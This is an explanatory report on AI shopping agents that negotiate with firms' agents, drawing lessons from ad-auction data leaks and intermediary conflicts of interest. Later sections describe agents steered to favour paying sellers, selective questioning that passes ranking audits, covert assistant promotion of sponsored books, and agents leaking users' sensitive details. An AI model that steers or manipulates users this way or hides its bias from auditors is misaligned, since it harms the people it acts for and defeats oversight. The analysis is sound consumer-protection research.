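# Protecting users when their AI agents deal with other firms' agents

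## How a user's agent and a firm's agent do business

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in steps. A language model plans what to do, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, looks at the result, and repeats the cycle until it finishes or gives up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by this loop, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Since the autumn of 2026, millions of people in North America have had an agent that can shop, send email and spend money for them, and businesses have begun to use their own agents on the other side of these dealings. When two such agents meet, the user is absent from most of the conversation, and much depends on how the software handles her money and personal information.

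### The parties

In economics, an agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses the word for both sides of a market. A consumer who sends out an assistant is a principal, and so is a business that deploys an agent to deal with customers or their agents. A user's agent acts for a person, and a firm's agent acts for the seller, insurer or landlord that person is dealing with.

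The agent provider, the company that builds or runs the user's agent, may have its own commercial interests. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its personal agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. On the firm's side, Shahidi and colleagues distinguish suppliers that train their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from those that adapt someone else's model for a particular job, such as Sierra and Decagon. A chat between two agents can easily involve four or five companies.

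Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why people delegate to agents. The agent may make better decisions than the user would, or it may make about equally good or even somewhat worse decisions for far less effort. The second reason makes protection harder, since someone who delegates to save effort is unlikely to check the agent's work closely.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a woman's refrigerator has failed. She asks her agent to replace it and allows it to spend up to $900. The agent knows her postcode, the size of the gap in her kitchen, her deadline, and that she stores insulin, which has to stay cold. A seller has a model that fits, and the seller's agent would accept $600 for it. Neither agent starts out knowing the other's figure.

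A transaction begins with the user's instruction to her agent, which the seller doesn't see. The agent provider generally can see it, because the agent runs on the provider's computers. Muse, for example, works from its own virtual machine in the cloud, with its own browser, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. The instruction will also be incomplete. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person cannot spell out everything she wants, and that an agent can misread what she does spell out. Agents fill the gaps with information they already have about her. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, as assistants that learn what matters to the user. They can work through whatever email and other accounts she connects. Such an agent might learn about the insulin from a pharmacy receipt, even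 if she never mentioned it.

A seller first receives information about the user when her agent searches for a product. Shopify's software runs a large number of online shops, and its *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes ready-made commands that agents can use to search its catalogue, build a cart, start a checkout, hand over to the buyer and track the order. A shop can log the queries it receives. If the agent filters for refrigerators under $900 that fit a 70-centimetre gap and can reach her postcode by Friday, the shop knows most of her negotiating position before any conversation starts.

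The agent first has to find out how the shop wants to deal with it. Until now, usually either the shop blocked the agent, or the agent signed in as the user and could do anything she could. In October 2026 Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard that allows levels of access between these two. A firm publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file identifies the firm and specifies how an agent can sign a user in, which data interfaces it may use, and where to reach the firm's own agent if there is one. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and require her approval for a booking.

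Users normally sign in on the firm's own page through OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access without handing it a password. The access lasts until the user or the firm revokes it. The firm sees the agent's data requests, page visits and conversation as a single session, which the protocol's designers present to companies as a way to understand customers' behaviour across channels. The seller can therefore connect what the woman's agent looked at with what it later said.

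The two agents now exchange information, in ordinary text with structured data attached, and each side declares whether a person or an AI is speaking. In the protocol's own example, a user has bought a jacket that is not warm enough. The user's agent asks the clothing company's agent about a return, and has the user sign in only when the company needs to see the order. The refrigerator purchase could work the same way. The seller's agent needs measurements to suggest a model and a postcode to quote for delivery, and the date is of some use too. It doesn't need to know about the insulin, but the user's agent could easily mention it when pressing for early delivery. The seller can keep whatever the user's agent writes, and the supplier of the seller's agent and the developer of the underlying model may also see it. The woman sees it only if her agent's provider shows it to her.

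Each side has a private walk-away price, the worst price at which it would still accept a deal. The seller's is $600, and the woman's is $900 if her spending limit is also her true maximum. At any price *p* between the two, she gains 900 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 600, for a total of $300. Her share is $250 at a price of $650, but only $50 at $850. Both sides see the offers, but neither should see the other's limit. If her agent reveals the $900 limit or shows that she cannot wait, the seller's agent has little reason to offer a price near $600. Most web shops post fixed prices, so this stage often involves only which model, discount or delivery slot the seller offers, and the evidence on open bargaining comes mainly from experiments with agents on both sides.

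When the user's agent commits to a purchase, it accepts the total, the model, the delivery date and the shop's standing terms. The price becomes an obligation, and both sides have a record of what the agent accepted. Providers involve the user in different ways. PPC Land reports that Muse asks before it spends money. Subscribers in the United States approve their Dots' purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). A user can also give permission in advance, in which case she may never read the terms. Shop, Shopify's shopping app, tells users who do this that they are responsible for what the agent buys, and that the agent agrees to the store's refund, return and cancellation policies on their behalf. Shop suggests they tell the agent to avoid stores whose policies they would not accept.

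Payment involves at least one more company. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*, an explainer from an industry foundation for agent standards, says that the merchant needs to know which agent is ordering, the payment provider needs proof that the user authorised the purchase, and the agent needs a way to pay without seeing or storing a card number. Muse uses a new card for each transaction, so a number stolen from the shop should be of little use. The payment company sees the merchant and the amount. Proof of authorisation is less settled. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that version 1.0 of the protocol came out in November without signed approvals or payments tied to an approval, and that both are still planned.

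The shop does need her name and full address to deliver the order, and it passes them to the carrier. Her agent can then track the order. Until this point the shop knew only roughly where she lived, from her postcode. Now it can link her exact address to everything her agent wrote earlier in the session.

When the refrigerator arrives, it is two centimetres too wide for the gap, and the woman's agent can pursue the dispute much as it pursued the purchase. In one of OpenAI's examples for Dots, an agent notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In a dispute, the agents mostly exchange claims about what happened. The seller has its copy of the conversation, and the provider has the log of the woman's agent, which may show whether that agent misread the width of the gap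 or the seller's agent misstated the width of the refrigerator. The woman may have neither record, and Shop warns that an attempt to dispute a purchase made by a user's agent might not succeed.

### Who sets the rules

How much of this anyone can supervise depends on who governs the two agents. In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose whatever controls it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept shared rules, either agreed among themselves or set by a platform. In an open environment, no central body governs. Agents there should distrust each other by default and verify what they can, though participants may still create some minimal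 order by voluntarily adopting common standards.

Reid and colleagues write for organisations and treat consumers' agents mostly as background, so applying their scheme to the refrigerator purchase takes some judgement. If the woman buys through a retailer's own assistant, and that assistant consults the retailer's own pricing agent, she is under singular governance. One company holds all the logs and can fix what breaks, but it is also the seller, so the arrangement isn't necessarily safe for her. Governance would be federated if she bought through a marketplace that binds both buyers' and sellers' agents to its terms and can expel the ones that cheat. Shop has a modest version of this in its conditions for personal agents, which forbid them to bypass its limits on automated traffic.

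If her agent instead finds an appliance dealer on the web, the setting is open. General consumer law still applies, but no shared set of rules covers the agents. The Personal Agent Protocol probably belongs here rather than in the federated setting, despite its long list of corporate partners, because firms adopt it voluntarily and each decides for itself what agents may do. It specifies how the agents connect and what access the user grants, but it doesn't ensure that either agent bargains honestly. Most consumer dealings will probably fall in this third setting, though platform rules will cover parts of it. According to Reid and colleagues' analysis, the controls in this setting are largely beyond the power of any single organisation. Consumers have far less power than organisations do.

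### What is in use in December 2026

Agents that buy from ordinary web shops are already a mass product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's agent, Muse, since its release on 8 September. A quarter of them used it every day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200, according to Osmonbekov. These are the company's own figures, and the 10 million may include people who never bought anything with the agent. But Zuckerberg also said that Meta had to ask Stripe, the payment processor, to raise credit limits in the first week, which suggests that people were buying through the agent.

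OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20 and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), which gives no user numbers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. An agent that does so uses a shop's website as a human customer would, so the shop doesn't need an agent of its own.

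Dealings between two agents are at a much earlier stage. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that firms' customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, such as answering queries from a handbook, and strict limits. Consumers' agents were only starting to appear as "users" of those services.

Sierra has since announced wider support for the Personal Agent Protocol. Park reports that, according to Sierra, every Shopify store now publishes the protocol's file automatically, Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits, and more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, have joined as design partners. But when Park checked on 17 November, the files of three Shopify stores and of Mercury, a financial company that Sierra lists as a live user, still followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent built only for the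 new version could not have used them.

The live services are also fairly simple. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which go out only after passing the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and retrieve bookings, but is still developing a way to complete a purchase inside the conversation. Sierra also names Synchrony, a consumer lender, but describes it in the body of the announcement as still exploring how to help agents find products. None of these functions involves negotiating a price.

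Walmart helped to develop the protocol, but neither it nor any other retailer seems to have published a count of sales that its own agent concluded with a customer's agent. The technical standards are also still unsettled. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Google and Shopify have their own standard for purchases, the Universal Commerce Protocol, and that Stripe and Shopify also back a Visa-run rival to the Personal Agent Protocol. AAIF concedes that no single protocol yet covers a full purchase across the whole web.

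Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to shift from clicking through websites as people do to dealing directly with businesses' agents. She told analysts that adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses are wary of giving up their relationship with the customer. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Amazon has already banned Muse from its store.

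## What advertising auctions show, and how far the comparison holds

Long before people had AI agents, firms' software traded information about consumers in programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of advertising space. The trade is enormous, and regulators have examined two of its failures in some detail. It is probably the closest precedent for markets in which programs pass on personal data without the person present. How far this precedent applies to AI agents depends on what caused the failures.

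### From page load to advertisement

Suppose the woman with the broken refrigerator uses her phone to open an article about storing insulin. The publisher sells the article's advertising space while the page loads, usually through real-time bidding, which means a separate auction each time a visitor is due to see an advertisement.

Three kinds of company sit between the publisher and the advertisers. A supply-side platform sells for the publisher, a demand-side platform bids for advertisers, and an exchange runs the auction. Geoghegan (2025), in *What is Real Time Bidding?*, notes that large companies often play more than one of these roles.

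The auction starts with a bid request, a message describing the visitor and the page. Code in the page gathers the details from the visitor's phone, and the supply-side platform passes them to the exchange. There are two common formats for this message. Google sets one, and the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, maintains the other, OpenRTB. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) lists the fields that matter most for privacy, and a request can contain some or all of them.

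| Part of the request | Fields | What it could reveal here |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address of the page, topic | She is reading about insulin |
| Device | Manufacturer and model, operating system, browser, mobile provider, screen size | A combination that may be rare enough to single out her phone |
| User | Identifiers set by the exchange and the bidder, year of birth, gender, interests, record of consent | A link between this visit and earlier ones |
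| Location | Latitude and longitude, postcode | Where she is, possibly at home |

The exchange sends a copy to many demand-side platforms at once. Each works out what the woman's attention is worth to its clients, often with help from another company that tries to recognise her and adds whatever advertisers or data brokers have on file. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this helps a platform win, because a bidder with more specific knowledge of a desirable viewer can outbid the others. The exchange picks the winner, whose advertisement appears. The winning platform can also match its identifier for her with the exchange's, so it can recognise her more easily next time. All of this happens in a fraction of a second.

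Losing bidders receive the data because a platform can't price the chance to reach this woman until it has some information about her. The exchange therefore has to send out the request before anyone has won. If 40 platforms receive it, 39 of them get her details without showing her an ad.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that an auction for advertising space can run on the time of day, the country and the content of the page, without any data about an individual. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote on its technology blog that buyers had pressed publishers to share as much data as possible, particularly location and browsing history.

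Contracts are the main barrier to a losing bidder keeping its copy of the data. Exchanges forbid the practice in their terms, but the FTC cites experts who found few if any technical controls behind such promises. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, cites an industry document to the same effect in *RTB online ad auctions*, a file on its legal cases. In that document, the IAB's technical arm concedes that there are "no technical measures" to control the data. An exchange cannot see inside a bidder's database, so it cannot directly check whether the bidder deleted anything.

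### How often the data goes out

The best-known estimates of scale, from ICCL's *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), are 294 billion broadcasts a day in the United States and 197 billion in Europe, or 747 a day for the average American and 376 for the average European. ICCL calls this the biggest data breach on record, although nobody broke in and the auctions were working as designed.

ICCL based its counts on 30 days of industry figures from a confidential source, combined with census data and an assumption that 90% of people were online. Outsiders can't check the source, and ICCL isn't a neutral observer, because it has taken parts of the industry to court. But not all the errors inflate the counts. The figures leave out Facebook and Amazon, so ICCL regards them as low. The 747 figure is also an unweighted average of the report's figures for the 50 states and Washington DC, which gives Wyoming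 as much weight as California. Dividing 294 billion by the US population gives nearly 900.

A publisher can also offer one advertising space through several exchanges at once, which probably produces several broadcasts, so the number of broadcasts is not the number of advertisements. The estimates also don't show how many companies received each broadcast. The FTC refers to potentially dozens of bidders per auction. ICCL cites much longer lists of companies that may receive data. Xandr, an advertising platform now owned by Microsoft, said it might send data to 1,647 companies, and Google allowed 4,698 to receive data about Americans. Presumably far fewer companies receive any one request.

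### What one bidder kept

ICCL's figures give little information about what recipients do with the data. The most detailed account of that is the FTC's complaint against a data broker, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*. Mobilewalla bid on behalf of clients, and the FTC alleges that it kept the information in the bid requests even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms prohibited this. By Mobilewalla's own estimate, about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and mid-2020 came from auctions. In that time, according to the FTC, it gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations. A phone's operating system assigns these identifiers so that advertisers can recognise the phone.

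The codes contain no names, but the address where a phone spends every evening more or less identifies its owner. Mobilewalla built lists of pregnant women and of Hispanic churchgoers for clients. It could draw a boundary around a protest long after the event and find the phones that had been there. For one client, it drew boundaries around certain healthcare centres and the homes of a group of nurses so that a competitor could poach the staff. The FTC also alleges that it tried to track union organisers, and that it passed on thousands of coordinates for a set of phones, with the names of the apps that supplied them, including the gay dating app Grindr. Clients could use the lists to target advertisements, but the FTC classes the work on nurses and union organisers as non-advertising uses, which the exchanges prohibited.

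The exchanges' contracts evidently didn't prevent any of it. Mobilewalla obtained location data for more than 183 million devices in 2021, and the FTC says the collection continued into 2022, "until news outlets exposed its business practices." The company settled, so no court tested the allegations. *FTC Settles With Data Brokers That Sold Political, Pregnancy Info* (Claims Journal, 2024) reports that Mobilewalla disagreed with many of them. The device counts, however, come largely from Mobilewalla itself.

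### Where regulators stand

The FTC's order against Mobilewalla became final on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into Mobilewalla*. It bars the company from collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. The case was the first in which the FTC alleged that collecting auction data for other purposes was an unfair practice. The order came out of a settlement and binds only Mobilewalla.

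The commissioners disagreed about the legal theory in statements printed with the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from other parts of the case, accepted the claim that collecting the data was unfair. He argued that the exchanges' contracts also protected the public, and that Mobilewalla exposed people to a risk far beyond their knowledge or control by breaking them. Melissa Holyoak replied that the FTC had alleged almost nothing to show how collection by itself injured anyone, and that breaking a contract with another business is not automatically unfair to consumers. The same dispute could arise over a shop that stores everything a user's agent writes but has not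 yet used it.

In the most recent decision, on 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined Xandr 92 million kroner (about €8.6 million) over auctions for advertising space in Grindr. Rijo (2026) reports in *Norway fines Microsoft's Xandr NOK 92m over Grindr users' sensitive data* that when people in Norway opened the app, Xandr in many cases relayed their data to "potentially thousands" of companies. To establish the violation, the authority needed only an advertising identifier, an IP address and the fact that someone was using Grindr. Using Grindr indicates a person's sexual orientation, so the app's name was enough to make the whole message sensitive.

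Xandr argued that it had followed Grindr's instructions and that obtaining consent was Grindr's job. Datatilsynet rejected this argument. *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), published by the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, summarizes the principle as "accountability cannot be outsourced." Datatilsynet held that Xandr shared responsibility for the data, and that each company that shares responsibility must check for itself that consent is valid and covers what it does.

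The decision is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. The ruling came nearly seven years after the January 2020 complaint, and the conduct had ended in April 2020. Datatilsynet also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about Grindr users' data while it knew it was under investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The authority based the fine on Xandr's own revenue rather than Microsoft's, and Xandr could still appeal when the decision came out. In Ireland, ICCL failed to get the courts to make the regulator investigate the security of Google's auctions, but a Brussels court ruled against the industry's consent system in May 2025. Neither the Norwegian nor the American decision stops exchanges from broadcasting bid requests.

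### What carries over to AI agents

Some designers want AI agents to broadcast their users' requirements, though agents don't have to work this way. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a marketplace for agents modelled on real-time bidding. In its example, a user needs to travel to Beijing tomorrow and will spend at most $3,000. The exchange broadcasts these requirements to competing groups of agents, collects three offers and picks one. The two losing groups also learn that the user is in a hurry and what the budget is. The proposal includes a component for privacy-preserving computation, but in the example every bidder receives the budget. In the refrigerator case, this design would reveal the woman's $900 limit before any bargaining began. An ordinary request for quotes also discloses information, though on a smaller scale. If her agent writes to ten dealers and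 buys from one, the other nine have still received a description of her needs.

The comparison holds only in part for speed. An advertising auction ends too quickly for anyone to review the bid request. Two agents exchange messages more slowly, so a person could in principle read along, but few will, because people delegate to save effort. Asking the user for approval before payment doesn't help much either, because by then the agent has already told the seller whatever it was going to tell.

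The comparison holds better for the intermediaries. Xandr worked for both the selling and the buying side of the Grindr auctions and earned money from the sharing, which Datatilsynet treated as a major factor in setting the fine. Google also runs tools on both sides of advertising auctions. An agent provider that collects a fee from sellers, as Meta plans to, is similarly paid by the other side of the deal. In both cases, users are unlikely to notice when something goes wrong. Most people in Mobilewalla's database had never heard of the company. If the woman's agent reveals that she cannot wait, she will see a price of $850 but nothing to show that it might have been $650.

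### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody represents the woman in the auction. The platforms work for the publisher and the advertisers, and her phone supplies the data. Her own agent could refuse to give her year of birth, ask why the seller wants it, or try another shop. This is the biggest difference, and it matters in both cases. Mobilewalla relied on its suppliers to obtain consent, and Xandr relied on Grindr. Neither did much to check, and no one in the chain was responsible for checking on the user's behalf. A user's agent could do this, provided it is loyal to her and can judge what to withhold.

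Having a representative might also weaken her legal position. Ferguson's argument depended on people having no reasonable way to avoid what Mobilewalla did. A seller could answer that this customer sent an agent to talk to the seller, and that the agent was free to keep quiet.

The second difference is that agents write free text, while a bid request has a fixed set of fields. A regulator can read the bid request's specification and see the most sensitive information a message could contain, and an exchange can delete the location field from every request with one line of code. An agent doesn't have to state the user's gender just because a format has a field for it, so a careful agent can disclose much less than a bid request does. But free text also lets a careless agent disclose things that no advertising format has a field for, such as the insulin in the refrigerator and the reason the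 woman can't wait until Monday. No simple filter will catch every way of phrasing these. The Grindr case suggests that catching every phrasing still wouldn't be enough, since even the name of an app disclosed something intimate. To prevent that kind of disclosure, the agent would have to work out what a reader could infer.

A purchase from one shop also involves fewer recipients than an advertising auction, perhaps half a dozen companies against dozens of bidders for a single advertisement. That should make leaks rarer and easier to trace. But each recipient gets more information. A losing bidder receives a code and has to work out whose it is, whereas the shop that sells the refrigerator gets a name, an address and the whole conversation. The number of recipients is also small partly because shopping used to be laborious, and agents are about to change that.

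### What optimists expect

Shahidi and colleagues base their case for agents on transaction costs, the effort of finding prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side delivers. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape how firms and markets are organised. Agents could do much of this work for very little money. They can ask for many quotes in parallel, keep trying after repeated failures, and draw on experience from millions of transactions. A person who buys a home once a decade could then bargain like someone who buys one every week. Agents might also improve privacy, since people use intermediaries partly to conceal who is buying.

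These predictions come from theory. Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion and deliberately confusing prices, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. (One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.) The gains they describe also conflict somewhat with the user's privacy. If asking for another quote takes no effort, a good agent will ask for fifty, and the number of companies that learn about the refrigerator will start to approach the number in an auction. The user could have the savings without most of the exposure if her agent asked for prices in general terms and gave details only to the seller it chose. The auction can't work that way as long as bidders insist on knowing whom they are bidding for.

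In Digiday's *The case for and against agentic media buying*, publishers describe a supply chain full of companies that each take a cut. They hope that buyers' agents will remove these intermediaries by dealing directly with publishers' systems. Omnicom, a large advertising group, has been testing such purchases.

The advertising industry is writing standards for how agents deal with each other. In October 2025, a group of advertising technology companies launched the Ad Context Protocol, a common language in which buyers' and publishers' agents can discuss and book advertising space. IAB Tech Lab, which maintains OpenRTB, has its own framework for running agents inside the auction. Koran, in *Agentic advertising protocols and privacy*, argues that the new standards improve transparency. He defines agentic advertising as a set of methods for automating communication and negotiation between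 buyers and sellers of online media. Both parties are companies, and the person who will see the advertisement still has no agent.

Users might still benefit if agents replace the auctions, because less of their data would leak. When two agents book space for a whole campaign in advance, the publisher has less need to announce each visitor to dozens of bidders. If agents only help companies bid in the existing auctions, the bid requests go out as before. It is not yet settled which role agents will play. Jeff Green of The Trade Desk, which runs a large demand-side platform and earns its money in the open market, told analysts that agents make sense only at the scale of that market and that direct links would amount to hundreds of thousands of tiny advertising networks.

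Other critics in Digiday's account expect agents to bring back the opacity that the industry had begun to reduce. When a buying agent pursues a target and the selling agent discloses little, the advertiser may no longer know where its advertisements ran, what data the agents used, or whether they used it lawfully. Craig Tuck, of the publishers' advertising company Ozone, has no doubt that some intermediaries will exploit this. Even an advertiser with a budget and professional buyers would struggle to find out what its own agent had done. Neither side has much evidence so far. Paul Bannister of Raptive, who hopes to cut out the middlemen, said that his company's trial purchases had involved budgets "in the dollars."

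## Checking that the agent works for the user

The woman's agent may keep her secrets and bargain well but still choose the wrong refrigerator because a seller paid its provider. Businesses have had this problem with their own intermediaries, especially in advertising.

### Intermediaries that served two sides

Large advertisers hire media agencies to plan campaigns and buy advertising space. In 2016 the Association of National Advertisers, which represents these clients in the United States, published an investigation it had commissioned from the corporate investigations firm K2 Intelligence. K2 interviewed about 150 people in confidence and concluded that cash rebates and other undisclosed practices were pervasive. Media companies paid the rebates by returning part of the clients' spending to the agencies, which kept the money. K2 reported rebates from under 2% to about 20% of spending.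 Some agency groups also bought space and resold it to clients at markups of about 30% to 90%, and buyers described pressure to spend clients' money on that space. K2 named no agencies, and the agencies' trade association attacked the report as one-sided. Still, these clients were already paying their agencies, so a fee alone evidently doesn't keep an intermediary loyal.

Google's position was stronger than any agency's, because it supplied the seller's tool, the buyer's tool and the auction between them. Publishers use its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), to manage their ad space and choose among offers. Advertisers bid through Google Ads, and the two sides meet on Google's exchange, AdX. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a practice called Last Look, which let Google see the winning bid from rival exchanges and then bid slightly more. Publishers were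 relying on DFP to get them the best price, but it was showing Google the other bidders' offers. An agent provider that also runs a shop could similarly look at the quotes other sellers send to its users' agents and slightly undercut them.

On 17 April 2025 a US federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. She rejected a third claim, about advertisers' tools. EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026) cites the opinion as saying that AdX took a 20% cut for more than a decade and that Google's ad server delivered an estimated 91% of the relevant ads worldwide in 2022.

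The European Commission found fault with the buyer's tool, Google Ads, as well. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, it concluded in September 2025 that DFP gave AdX an unfair advantage in bidding and that Google Ads steered most of its demand to AdX. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026), and gave the company 60 days to propose a remedy for the conflict of interest.

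In the American case, Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 to make Google sell AdX. Google must instead connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system through which publishers collect bids from many exchanges, and it may not bring back Last Look. Google Ads may not favour Google's own tools when it bids for ad space on the open web. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The terms will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted. Most take effect 60 days after the final judgment. The court had apparently not entered that judgment when EconoTimes reported on 20 October, so few of the terms can be in force yet. The Commission has said that only a partial sale would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026), but it had not ordered one when the US ruling came out.

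Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, objects that the judge played down evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one way of favouring itself with another. If Montoya is right, the remedy will work only if the court's monitor spots the next replacement. Rules about how an AI agent should behave would need the same kind of checking, and the checker would first need to know what to look for.

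### How a provider can gain from a worse deal

An agent provider has at least four ways to earn more when its user does worse.

| Source of gain | What the user would see | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: the seller pays a share of each sale | A confident recommendation of a dearer model | The agent picks a product more often once that product pays |
| Paid placement: the seller pays to be on the shortlist | Perhaps a "sponsored" label, otherwise a short list of plausible options | Paying products appear more often, or cheaper ones go missing, even if the final choice among those listed is fair |
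| Own products: the provider owns the shop, the payment service or the goods | Purchases that keep going through the same company | The provider's offer beats an identical offer under another name |
| Data: the provider profits from what it learns about her | Questions that seem to have little to do with refrigerators | The agent asks for facts that never affect its choice, or prefers sellers that send more data back |

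The information a user sees is nearly useless for detecting disloyalty, because an honest agent could have produced almost all of it. If the agent recommends a more expensive refrigerator, for example, that refrigerator might really be better. The user sees one recommendation and can't tell what the agent would have recommended if nobody had paid to influence it.

There is a recent precedent on providers favouring their own products. In *Alphabet* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google Search ranked Alphabet's own services for comparing shops and booking flights, trains and lodging more favourably than others. An agent is in some ways harder to investigate than a search engine, which at least displays a page of rivals that an investigator can count.

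A provider can also steer the choice before the agent compares any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that asks about the sponsored product's best feature. Suppose the sponsored refrigerator is very quiet but expensive to run. The agent asks the woman whether noise bothers her, she truthfully says yes, and it never asks about electricity bills. A second program, with no information about sponsorship, then ranks the models correctly on the answers it has and puts the quiet one first. The test used synthetic shoppers and doesn't show how much real customers lose this way, but it does show that an agent could favor the sponsor and still pass an audit that checks only the ranking.

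### What moves an agent's choice

Even without a payment, agents do not choose as a careful shopper would. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues at Columbia University, Yale University and the company MyCustomAI, tested agents in a simulated shop called ACES. The shop used eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An agent saw the eight products in a category in two rows of four and had to put one in the cart. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling positions and varying prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also placed labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, so a difference in sales between products with and without a label is an effect of the label and not of the product's quality.

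They fitted the results to a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. Each product *j* gets a score *U*ⱼ, the sum of the effects of its position, labels, price and reviews, and the agent picks it with probability

exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the score falls by 1.623 times the logarithm of the price. The two effects cancel when the price is exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, times as high. By this model, a refrigerator at $850 in the top row would sell as well as the same one at $400 in the bottom row. The experiment changed prices by much less, so this probably stretches the model too far, but position clearly matters a great deal.

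| Effect in ACES | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product with a 10% chance gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The same product gets an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | About double | About double | 17% |
| Average gain in market share from a rewritten description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

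All three models marked down products with a sponsored label, but the shop's own endorsement helped a product far more than the label hurt it. Shops and sellers can exploit both tendencies. The models also made plain mistakes. GPT-4.1, for example, failed to pick the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price gap was small.

For the last row of the table, a second AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of the cases, the new text made no significant difference. In the rest, the difference was as large as 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover.

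In Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents search for businesses, write to them, receive proposals and pay. Every model in the study strongly tended to accept the first proposal, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better proposal. An agent that does this would lose most of the benefit of asking ten dealers for a quote. The provider could reduce the problem by holding all replies until a deadline and shuffling them before the model reads any.

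These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. Allouah and colleagues found that newer releases made fewer mistakes on simple tests, such as staying within a budget, so some of the weaknesses have probably shrunk. But position bias did not steadily decline. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row.

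### Telling steering from bias

A model biased toward the top row favors it whoever is paying, whereas steering makes the choice depend on what the provider earns. The woman overpays in either case, but the remedies differ. A developer can fix a bias with better engineering and has every reason to do so, while a provider loses money when it stops steering.

AI assistants can strongly steer what people choose. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) summarizes experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used ordinary search chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, about what chance would produce. When a conversational assistant promoted those books, the figure was 61.2%, and most participants didn't notice the promotion. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve models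 and found that adding a short request for a neutral comparison cut them by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in each of OpenAI's models.

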